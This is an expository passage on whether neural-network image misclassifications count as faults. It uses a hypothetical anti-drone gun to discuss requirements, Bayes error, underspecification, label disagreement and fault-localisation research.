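Whether engineers can conclude that the network meets the requirement also depends on the size of the trial. If it mislabels 80 of 10,000 aircraft, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.96%. If it mislabels 8 of 1,000, the measured rate is still 0.8%, but the 95% upper limit rises to about 1.4%, so they cannot rule out that the network breaks the requirement.

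If a developer writes a lenient requirement to get rid of faults, Avižienis and colleagues would still allow an engineer to say that the fault is in the specification. Suppose a gun shoots at everything the network labels "drone". At a rate of 0.8%, it will fire at one in every 125 light aircraft that pass, on average. The network meets the 1% limit, but no air force would accept this, because the limit is far too high.

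A requirement that a classifier never mislabel a picture can be too strict to satisfy. If some pictures of distant aircraft are indistinguishable from pictures of drones, every classifier will mislabel some of them. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the given inputs is called the Bayes error, and if it is above zero, no network can meet the requirement.

Engineers already write many requirements for learned components as probabilities. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an aviation company's perception system in which 19 of the 21 requirements were probabilistic. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends stating the operating conditions in which each performance requirement must hold, including degraded camera sensors. This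 is the approach in the table's third row.

### Stability under small changes

Engineers can also specify properties that a classifier should have whatever an aircraft looks like. The most studied is stability, which means that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label. Suppose the network labels a picture x "aircraft". It is stable around x if

score("aircraft", x′) > score("drone", x′)

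for every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than ε, a small number that the engineers choose. This is precise enough for formal verification, in which a program tries to prove mathematically that the property holds for every such x′. If it finds a picture that looks the same to a person but gets the label "drone", the network has violated a written specification.

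The gun's misclassification need not violate a specification that requires stability. The network may label the picture of the light aircraft "drone" and give every picture close to it the same label, in which case the network is stable but wrong. Even a network that labels every picture "drone" would meet the specification.

Stability also covers few of the images that matter. Geng and colleagues studied networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one test image of a 1, even the closest training image differed by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing that training image by no more than 0.2 per pixel made the network read it as an 8, so a proof of stability around it cannot extend far enough to include the test image. They report that regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

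They propose using the network's internal activity as the specification. A neuron computes one of the sums in a layer and is active if its sum is positive. Each digit's pattern consists of the neurons that were active in at least 99% of its training images and those that were inactive in at least 99%. The researchers proved that the network labels every input matching the pattern for 1 as a 1. That pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%.

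This is a much larger region, but the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check. The proof shows that inputs with this pattern get the label 1, but it cannot show that they really are 1s. A similar proof for the gun might show that every picture with the "drone" pattern gets the label "drone", including the picture of the light aircraft.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a different partial substitute, called a perception contract. For each state of the system, the contract lists a set of outputs that must include everything the perception module produces in a stated environment. Engineers can then try to prove that the whole system stays safe for any output in the set, for example that a car stays in its lane. If the gun's contract lists both "aircraft" and "drone" for a light aircraft in range, the wrong label "drone" conforms to the contract, and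 the rest of the weapon must be safe with either label. If the contract lists only "aircraft", a single wrong label shows that the network violates it.

### Does the model fit the need?

Kästner draws a more radical conclusion from the missing specification. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program or its specification meets the customer's needs. If a customer wants dates in the Hebrew calendar but the developers specify the Gregorian one, the date function may pass verification and still be useless to the customer.

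Kästner argues that training a model is more like writing requirements than like coding. A requirements engineer infers from interviews what the software should do, and training derives a labeling rule from data. The trained model can therefore count as a specification that comes from data. Turning the model into a running service is usually straightforward, and engineers can test the service's code in the ordinary way. The remaining task is validation, which means checking whether the model fits the need. One wrong prediction is not a reason to reject the model, and Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug".

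Most trained models, like the gun's, are deterministic, but his point still applies because there is no general rule to compare their outputs with.

The argument explains well why a review of the code finds nothing. It does less to show that there is no fault, because in the dependability vocabulary a specification that does not fit the need can be a development fault. Kästner acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with requirements. Users can read a written requirement and object to it, but most trained models are hard to interpret, so people have difficulty judging whether a model fits the need.

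*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning, Kästner and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle position. It describes desired behavior as a list of capabilities, such as recognizing pedestrians in wheelchairs, and measures how often the model fails at each one. It treats these capabilities as soft specifications, so one mistake does not make the model buggy, but a high error rate for one capability reveals a weakness that overall accuracy would not show.

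### Single events and confused classes

Other researchers do speak of bugs in trained models. DeepMind (2019) described methods for finding and eliminating them, and noted that ordinary testing measures average performance, although the worst case matters too. Kuwajima and colleagues say that in safety-critical systems the worst case matters more than the average. Safety requirements often concern single events, so recognizing a hundred light aircraft correctly does not excuse the gun's misclassifying the next one. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues that neglecting requirements can have dramatic consequences in some applications, and that requirements should shape the whole development process.

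A requirement about a single event can still contain a rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts with one malfunction, in which a component fails to confirm that a certain sign is present. The safety assessment of the whole system sets a numerical target for that event, from which engineers derive the component's performance requirement. Suppose the gun may fire at no more than one in a million aircraft, and independent safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 of the shots that wrong labels would cause. The network may then mislabel at most

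(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

of aircraft. Its actual rate of 0.8% is eight times too high. This limit has a better justification than the contract's 1%, because it comes from the harm that people are willing to risk.

The case for calling misclassifications bugs is stronger when they cluster. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested eight networks on six datasets for pairs of classes that a network often confuses, such as cellos and violins. For each pair, they measured how often the network mistook one class for the other. Where a picture could have several labels, they measured how often the network reported both classes when only one was present. They called a pair confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with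 80 classes, 178 of the 3,160 pairs met this definition.

Tian and colleagues then tested whether a tool could find these confused pairs without the correct labels. The tool, DeepInspect, records how often each neuron is active for each class that the network predicts, and flags two classes if their records are unusually similar. On COCO it flagged 394 pairs, of which 138 (35%) were truly confused, compared with about 6% for random guessing. These 138 were 78% of all the confused pairs. When they kept only the 1% of pairs with the most similar records, all 31 were truly confused. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only 21% of the top 1% were.

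Some confusions also recurred across networks. Three networks of different designs, all trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset to resist small image changes, confused cats with dogs, birds with deer, and cars with trucks. Tian and colleagues infer that these confusions come from the training data. In a preliminary test, they added 105 pictures of objects from confused pairs to the COCO data and retrained the network. Its confusion score for baseball bats and baseball gloves fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

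Like ordinary bugs, these confusions recur under conditions an engineer can describe, and in one trial they became less frequent after a targeted change. But Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs they find are probabilistic, since a network that confuses two classes still labels many pictures from those classes correctly. They also set their threshold relative to the network's own average. If a better network made one-tenth as many mistakes on every pair, the same 178 pairs would still count as confused. The study therefore shows where a network is weakest, but an engineer needs a separate requirement to decide whether that weakness is unacceptable.

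### Blaming the network, the assumptions or the requirement

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) make the choice of requirement part of the diagnosis in *From Failure to Alignment*. They use a standard formula from requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the environment hold and the machine behaves according to its specification S, the requirement R should be satisfied. If R is not satisfied, engineers may have assumed too much about the environment, written a vague or unrealistic requirement, or built a machine that does too little to satisfy it.

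Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian. With weather and clothing held constant, the network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. They call this a valid failure, because the car is supposed to operate where there are children. They would call a miss in extreme fog spurious if the car was never meant to drive in such fog, but they counted misses in fog set to 50% as valid, because a car could plausibly encounter those conditions.

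Changing either the training data or the braking logic reduced collisions with children. After the researchers trained the network further on 1,000 labeled examples of child pedestrians, collisions in the scenarios that had always failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. In another trial, they left the network unchanged but made the car brake gently starting at 30% confidence, which reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs. They also rewrote the requirement to state limits on visibility. These were small simulated trials of one type of detector, but they show that engineers could reasonably attribute the same failure to detect a child to the training data or to the braking logic.

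Rewriting the requirement, by contrast, can change the verdict without making the child any easier to detect. It may be the honest choice if the original requirement was impossible to meet, but then someone has to keep the car out of the conditions that the new version excludes. Engineers also have to keep track of which version applies. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) warns that inconsistencies build up in automotive projects when assumptions and targets change and teams do not carry the changes through every stage. A misclassification could then violate the safety team's requirement while meeting the one that the developers trained for.

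## Can a network misclassify when nobody made a mistake?

Even if every team works from the same requirement, a network may be unable to meet it, because its error rate cannot fall below the Bayes error. If engineers could show that the Bayes error explains a misclassification, they would have good reason to stop looking for a fault in the network. They would first have to rule out scarce training data, changed conditions and randomness in training.

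### The lowest possible error rate

Let η(x) be the probability that an object is a drone, given its picture x. The best possible classifier chooses the more probable label for each picture, so its chance of being wrong is the probability of the other label. The average of that chance over all pictures is the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give the formula as

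Bayes error = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}],

where E stands for the average.

Suppose the gun's network turns each picture into a single score, which keeps everything in the picture that helps to tell drones from aircraft. The scores of aircraft follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of drones follow the same curve with mean 4, and drones and aircraft are equally common. The probability that an object with score s is a drone is then

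η(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 4s)).

An object with a score of 2 is equally likely to be a drone or an aircraft, so the best rule is to label everything above 2 "drone". About 2.28% of aircraft score above 2 and the same share of drones score below it, so the Bayes error is also about 2.28%.

If the light aircraft scores 2.5, even the best classifier will mislabel it as a drone, because 88% of all objects with that score are drones.

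The engineers can move the threshold to protect aircraft, but then the gun misses more drones:

| Threshold | Aircraft labeled "drone" | Drones labeled "aircraft" | All objects mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.135% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 25% |

Moving the threshold makes one kind of misclassification rarer and the other more common, but it can't eliminate either. If safety requires the network to mislabel at most 0.1% of aircraft, the threshold has to be about 3.09, and the gun will fail to fire at 18% of drones.

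Engineers don't know η for real pictures, but they can estimate it by asking many people to label each picture and using the share who answer "drone". Ushio and colleagues describe a problem with this method on CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test pictures have 47 to 63 human labels each. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the measured error of an existing network, although no classifier can have an error below the true Bayes error. The researchers explain that people labeled pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the dataset's original labels effectively came from the full-sized pictures. The smaller pictures were harder to label, so people were less certain and the estimate came out too high.

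Probabilities from a computer can mislead in a similar way. A program is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the objects it gives an 80% chance of being drones are drones. Ushio and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated program can still give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. A program that gave every object near the gun a 50% chance of being a drone would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them are, but it would put the Bayes error at 50% instead of 2.28%. An engineer who blames the Bayes error for a misclassification therefore needs evidence that the picture is ambiguous.

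### Too few examples

A network can also do worse than the Bayes error because its engineers had too few pictures to learn from. Suppose a small sample leads the gun's engineers to set the threshold at 2.5 instead of 2. The gun will then mislabel 3.65% of objects. Of that, 2.28 percentage points are unavoidable and 1.37 come from the small sample.

A network with thousands of inputs needs far more data than a single threshold does. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 that labeled about 94.4% of test pictures correctly on average. When he removed 80% of the training pictures, accuracy fell to 87.5%, more than doubling the error rate. The removed pictures were ordinary, and no single one would have prevented the extra misclassifications.

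More data usually helps, but Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* that the best possible classifier is unattainable in practice, because data are finite and nobody knows the true distribution. Rare cases are especially easy to miss. If one aircraft in 100,000 is an autogyro, a random collection of 50,000 aircraft pictures has a 61% chance of containing none. Engineers who thought of autogyros could photograph some on purpose. But if the engineers had no reason to think of autogyros, it is hard to say that they made a mistake, even though the gap in the data helped cause the network to misclassify one.

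### Conditions that differ from the training data

Suppose the gun's network was trained on daytime pictures, and that dusk raises aircraft scores by 1 but leaves drone scores unchanged. At the old threshold of 2, the network now labels 15.9% of aircraft "drone" and mislabels 9.1% of all objects. The best threshold for dusk, 2.5, would reduce the total error to 6.7%, so better training could remove only 2.4 percentage points. Most of the increase in error comes from the poor light, which raises the Bayes error by making aircraft and drones look more alike.

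Training data can also contain clues that are missing when the network is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things that the pictures did not show, so the best possible classifier for the training pictures would use the ink. It would lose that clue when examining unmarked lesions.

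Dusk comes every day, so a team that left it out of the gun's training data has probably made a mistake. The team is harder to blame if an aircraft arrives in a color scheme nobody had used before. Both cases involve a mismatch between training and use, so a mismatch alone does not show that the engineers were careless.

### Equally good networks that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way on the same pictures often have different weaknesses, so a mismatch can't be the whole explanation. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Engineers can't use those tests to choose among the networks, though some may work much better than others in the field.

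D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of an epidemic. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and one with β = 0.4 and D = 5 both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day at first, so researchers can't tell them apart from early case counts. In a simulation, models that fit the early data equally well could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

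For image classifiers, they trained 50 networks of a common design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The researchers also took a larger network, BiT, already trained on another dataset, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the method of setting the new starting weights. They tested all 80 networks on heavily distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

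| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on standard pictures, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Their standard accuracy gave little indication of which would be most accurate on distorted pictures. Still, distortion affected accuracy far more than the seed did. Pixelation lowered the networks' average accuracy by 56 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between networks.

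The seed matters more for the label of a single picture. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 16% of standard ImageNet pictures on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet pictures. When two networks disagree, both labels may be wrong.

A medical experiment in the same study is closer to the gun's situation. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. If the gun's operators replaced its camera, a test with the old camera might not show which of several networks with equally good results would work best with the new one.

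Jordan later trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Their test accuracies ranged over 1.4 percentage points, but he estimated that their true accuracies on new pictures of the same kind had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Most of the apparent difference came from the limited size of the test set. For networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was also about 0.03 points on ordinary pictures but 0.26 on sketches, which supports D'Amour and colleagues' finding that seeds matter more in unfamiliar conditions.

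Jordan's networks had nearly equal true accuracy but made different mistakes. Of these networks, 36% labeled one test picture correctly and 61% labeled another correctly. The random seed can determine whether a network misclassifies pictures like these.

Lockfisch and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. With two exceptions, they could not statistically distinguish any network's accuracy from that of the best in its group. Yet networks of one design disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell pictures, and networks of another disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasound pictures. There were also pictures that all 50 networks in a group got wrong, and different starting weights would probably not have fixed those errors.

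Seeds can also affect stability under small changes to a picture. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, all with about 99.5% accuracy. They used a verification program to try to prove that each network was stable around each of 100 test pictures. At one size of change, the program succeeded for 54% of pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. The experiment was small, and some of the spread may come from the program's five-minute limit on each proof.

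Underspecification can also arise when a network keeps adjusting to new conditions after training. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a network adapt to blurred, unlabeled pictures by making its outputs more decisive. Five runs with different seeds reached nearly the same value of this objective, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the best value was only 34.6% accurate.

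If another seed would have produced the right label for the light aircraft, the seed helped cause the misclassification. It would still be odd to call the choice of seed a mistake, because the engineers had no reason to prefer another. They could not solve the problem by picking the network with the best test score, either. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half, the top quarter of networks on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

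To address underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing networks under the conditions that matter to the application and adding criteria for choosing among them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks under a constraint that made them rely on different features, then combined those features into one network that did better on unfamiliar data. They describe this as only a partial solution. Because such methods exist, a team that never tests its networks at dusk can't attribute their errors at dusk entirely to the random seed.

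### When people disagree about the label

Every misclassification discussed so far had a known right answer. Engineers usually get that answer from people, who can make mistakes that a later check can find. Two people can also disagree when neither has made an obvious mistake.

In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of photographs of data-center hardware, two people chose the same class for only 74% of the 1,057 pictures they both labeled. The researchers deliberately included pictures on which automatic labelers disagreed, so agreement on ordinary pictures might be higher.

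The same person can also label the same picture differently at different times. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person who supplied the reference labels for how much clouds hid a view relabeled 232 pictures three months later and changed 54% of the labels. Most changes were small. Of the 161 pictures that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the original. The written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from a view "mostly or completely hidden", but choosing between them still took judgment. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that carelessness and lack of expertise explain only some of the differences between labelers.

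If a network chooses one of two neighboring cloud classes and a labeler chooses the other, the network may not have misclassified the image. The light aircraft is different, because it has two people aboard whether or not the picture shows them, and that settles the right answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ObjectNet, whose labels come from how people took the photographs. When an annotator calls one of these labels wrong, the label may be correct and the object impossible to recognize. Disagreement over the light aircraft would therefore be evidence that the picture is ambiguous, but it would not make "drone" an acceptable answer.

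### Someone chose the camera

Even if the gun's network is the best possible, people may have made a mistake in designing the weapon. The Bayes error is a minimum only for a given set of inputs, and someone chose the camera that supplies them. People also chose the threshold and the conditions in which the gun may fire. The table shows how much these choices could matter in the worked example.

| Design | Aircraft labeled "drone" | Drones labeled "aircraft" |
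|---|---|---|
| One camera, threshold at 2 | 2.28% | 2.28% |
| One camera, with the threshold set as if shooting an aircraft were 1,000 times as bad as missing a drone | 0.01% | 39% |
| Two cameras that are equally good and make independent errors | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| One camera, firing only at close range, where the average scores are 0 and 6 | 0.135% | 0.135% |

The second row uses a threshold of 2 + ln(1,000)/4, or about 3.73. The third row is optimistic, since two cameras facing the same low sun would probably fail together. Still, a second camera could prevent about nine in ten of the misclassifications that no improvement to the network could. An air force that accepted the first design could not defend it by saying that the errors were unavoidable, because they were unavoidable only for a network with that camera. The designers could have chosen another camera or kept the gun from firing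 on the label alone.

This is a strong argument that the weapon can contain a fault even when its network is as good as possible. It fits the dependability vocabulary, in which a deliberate decision that turns out badly can be a development fault. Whether the decision was also a mistake depends on what the designers knew and what alternatives they had. A second camera might have been too heavy, or a shorter range might have let drones reach the airfield. Every design in the table mislabels some aircraft, so the people in charge eventually have to accept the remaining risk or give up the weapon.

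The argument does not show that anything in the network is incorrect. If the network already uses all the information in its pictures, no other weights would lower its overall error rate, and an engineer who blames the camera has not found a faulty weight. Some safety standards would say the network has a performance insufficiency, meaning that it is not capable enough for its task although nothing in it has broken. But the gun's engineers can't assume that their network is the best possible, because they can measure its error rate but only estimate the Bayes error. A poor choice of camera therefore does not rule out a problem in the training as well.

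## Can the cause of a misclassification be found?

Unless the picture of the light aircraft is hopelessly ambiguous, something in how engineers built the network probably led to the label "drone". They can look for the cause in the training code and settings, the training data, and the finished weights. Researchers have built tools for all three searches, but some warn that there may be nothing to find. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) says that misclassifications "do not necessarily imply the presence of a bug", because no network can guarantee a correct label every time. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) says the same about faults.

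Other definitions lead to a different answer. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam et al., 2023) defines a machine-learning bug as a difference between the existing and the required behavior of a component. If the gun's requirement covers the light aircraft, the gun has a bug even if nobody can find the cause. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova et al., 2024) calls something a fault only if the behavior is inadequate for the task and the root cause is a human error in developing or training the model. Under this definition, engineers can't call the misclassification evidence of a fault until they know its cause.

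If changing a suspected line of code, batch of pictures or group of neurons makes the network label the light aircraft correctly, it helped cause the misclassification. But many things with nothing wrong with them also helped cause it, perhaps including the random seed. An engineer should therefore also ask whether a reviewer could have recognized the suspected cause as wrong without knowing about the misclassification. The dependability vocabulary does not require this, because it lets people judge faults in hindsight. But the reviewers who carry out MIL-STD-882E's level-of-rigor tasks cannot rely on hindsight, because they examine the requirements, design and code before the gun is used.

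### Training code and settings

Developers do find faults in the programs that train networks. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 477 discussions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 582 problem reports and code changes from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. At least two researchers read each item and described the root cause of the problem. Only 149 of the 1,059 items concerned faults specific to neural networks.

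The researchers then interviewed 20 people who build neural networks, because they expected the websites to show mostly problems in code. The interviews added 226 instances and 27 types of fault not found on the websites. The final taxonomy sorts 375 instances into 92 types under five headings.

| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's type, layers and activation functions | Too many or too few layers |
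| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type and format of the arrays of numbers | Images stored with their color channels in the wrong position |
| Training | Data, preparation of data, loss function and settings | Wrong labels on training data |
| GPU usage | The graphics processors that do the arithmetic | A reference to the wrong processor |
| API | Calls to the software library | A missing or misplaced call |

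A further 21 developers answered a survey about 15 categories of these faults. At least half of them had met 13 of the 15.

An interviewee gave the example under "Tensors and inputs" and called it "a silent bug" because the program still ran. A reviewer can recognize this mistake, like the reversed color channels in the gun example, before anyone tests the network.

Other entries count as faults only because of the results. One interviewee's team thought it needed at least four layers in each half of its network, then found that about half as many worked better. Another interviewee found that changing the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, by a factor of 10 or 100 changed accuracy by up to 10 to 15%. No reviewer could have looked up the right number of layers or step size, so the developers had to train several networks and compare them.

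Engineers also can't use the taxonomy to estimate what share of misclassifications have a cause they could find. Humbatova and colleagues used only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and set aside items whose root cause they could not trace, so their method selected problems that somebody had solved.

Code can also contain a fault without causing any misclassification. In *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019) planted bugs in two classifiers from a popular software library. One was a small neural network and the other was logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. They used a program to make 1,308 copies, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. They then ran every copy on nine datasets and compared its accuracy with the original's.

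| Result of a run | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| The altered line ran, but accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or never finished | 27% | 18% |
| Accuracy changed | 9% | 5% |

The planted bugs left the results unchanged in about two-thirds of the neural network's runs and three-quarters of the others. Most of these bugs were what Avižienis and colleagues call dormant, because the program never reached them. Of the 464 runs in which the neural network's accuracy changed, 64 were slightly more accurate than the original. An engineer therefore can't conclude from good accuracy that the code is correct. The comparison may understate the bugs' effects, because a copy that mislabeled the same number of examples, but different ones, would count as unchanged.

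Thirteen of the copies, or 1%, were harder to catch. Each lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset but no more than 5 on any other. In one copy, a subtraction had become an addition. Its accuracy fell by 38 points on a dataset about body mass and by at most 1.3 points on the others, and the library's tests missed the bug. A similar bug in the gun's training code might pass every test in daylight and cause misclassifications only at dusk. A reviewer could still find it by comparing the line with the equation it implements, and restoring the minus sign would fix the problem.

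Some tools automate this kind of review. NeuraLint checks a training program against 23 rules, for example that neighboring layers must fit together. In the 2024 paper, Morovati and colleagues report that NeuraLint found 70.5% of the faults in 34 programs and raised no false alarms. Their tool, FL4Deep, also examines the data and the software used after training. On 100 faulty programs, its accuracy was 100% for differences in library versions between training and use, 84% for problems with data, and 69% for wrong loss functions. A mismatch between library versions is another cause that an engineer can recognize without seeing any wrong labels.

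Tools of this kind have done worse in tests by other researchers. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on planted faults and on real ones from Stack Overflow. The best tool found 31% of the known faults on average. GPT-4, a language model, found 91% when the researchers showed it the program and asked what was wrong.

That is a large improvement, and newer models may do better. But GPT-4 offered five to ten suggestions per program, and wrong ones do not lower this score. The real faults also came from public web pages, so GPT-4 may have seen both the faults and the answers in training.

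In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues found that most of the faulty programs could be repaired in more than one way, which makes it harder to identify a single cause. They changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times, and kept those that performed at least as well as the known repair. On average they found 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one, although four of the 22 faults had none. They found 291 for a program that read handwritten digits, whose planted fault was a bad choice of starting weights. When they also accepted the alternatives as correct answers, the best score of the older tools rose from 31% to 61%.

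Researchers who plant a fault know which setting they changed, but the gun's engineers would know only that dozens of different changes help. Since each of those changes removes the problem, the engineers couldn't determine from that alone which setting was wrong, or whether any was.

The evidence from real faults is also weaker than it appears. Jahangirova and colleagues, the same five researchers, examined 305 faults from collections that other teams had published as real. They checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all these conditions. After relaxing the data conditions for one kind of fault, the researchers tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49.

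Kim and colleagues use two of the nine real faults in their experiment as examples of what can go wrong. In one, the training "images" consisted entirely of ones or entirely of zeros. In the other, a programmer had apparently rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting this raised accuracy from 10% to 95%. This was a clear fault, but the repair in the published collection also included unrelated changes, such as a different batch size, so a tool that named only the actual mistake could lose points.

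All these experiments concern programs that perform badly overall. Kim and colleagues kept a planted fault only if it clearly lowered accuracy across the whole test set. The gun's network labels 99.2% of aircraft correctly, so it may show none of the symptoms the tools look for. The tools can help the engineers rule out ordinary mistakes, but if they find none, the engineers still won't know what caused the wrong label.

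### Training data

If the code and settings look sound, the engineers can check the training pictures. In the survey by Humbatova and colleagues, 95% of developers had encountered faults in training data, more than for any other category. Of those developers, 78% said such faults took a lot of effort to identify and fix.

A wrong label is the simplest case. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag labels that looked improbable, then asked people to check. About half of the labels people checked were wrong. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet set.

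These were labels on test data, so some answers recorded as misclassifications are correct. If someone labeled a picture of a violin "cello", a network that answers "violin" is marked wrong. Training data can contain the same mistakes. If the picture is clear, a reviewer can recognize a wrong label by looking at the picture, without knowing what the network does with it. It is much harder to show that a particular wrong label in the training data made the network mislabel the light aircraft.

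The most direct way to test whether a training picture caused the misclassification is to remove it and train the network again. Testing each of a million training pictures this way would mean training a million networks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

The calculation starts with the misclassified picture. For every weight, a program works out the rate of change of the loss on that picture, as it would in training. The result is a list of numbers, g(aircraft). The program makes a similar list, g(example), for a training picture. It then estimates how far the weights would move if that picture had been absent, and what the movement would do to the loss on the light aircraft:

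change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(aircraft) · H⁻¹ g(example),

where n is the number of training pictures. H is a table describing the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly the rates of change themselves vary as the weights move. Where the loss curves gently, removing one picture shifts the weights further.

A network with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures and the curvature is 0.05. One of the pictures shows an aircraft that somebody labeled "drone" by mistake. Raising the weight lowers the loss on that picture at a rate of 0.9, but raises the loss on the light aircraft at a rate of 0.8. If the mislabeled picture had been absent:

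change in weight ≈ (1/1,000) × (1/0.05) × (−0.9) = −0.018

change in loss ≈ 0.8 × (−0.018) ≈ −0.014

The wrong label did only a little harm. If the network gives "aircraft" a share of 0.2, its loss on the light aircraft is 1.61. The network's answer changes to "aircraft" only when the share passes 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69. The engineers would have to remove dozens of similar pictures to change the answer. In this example, no single picture is the cause of the misclassification, although the pictures together may be.

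The shortcut assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a real network has many hollows, and engineers often stop training before reaching the bottom of one. For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so programs approximate it. Koh and Liang tested the method by deliberately reversing 10% of the labels in a collection of emails that people had labelled as spam or ordinary mail. They found the wrong labels faster by starting with the most influential emails than by checking emails at random. But in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones.

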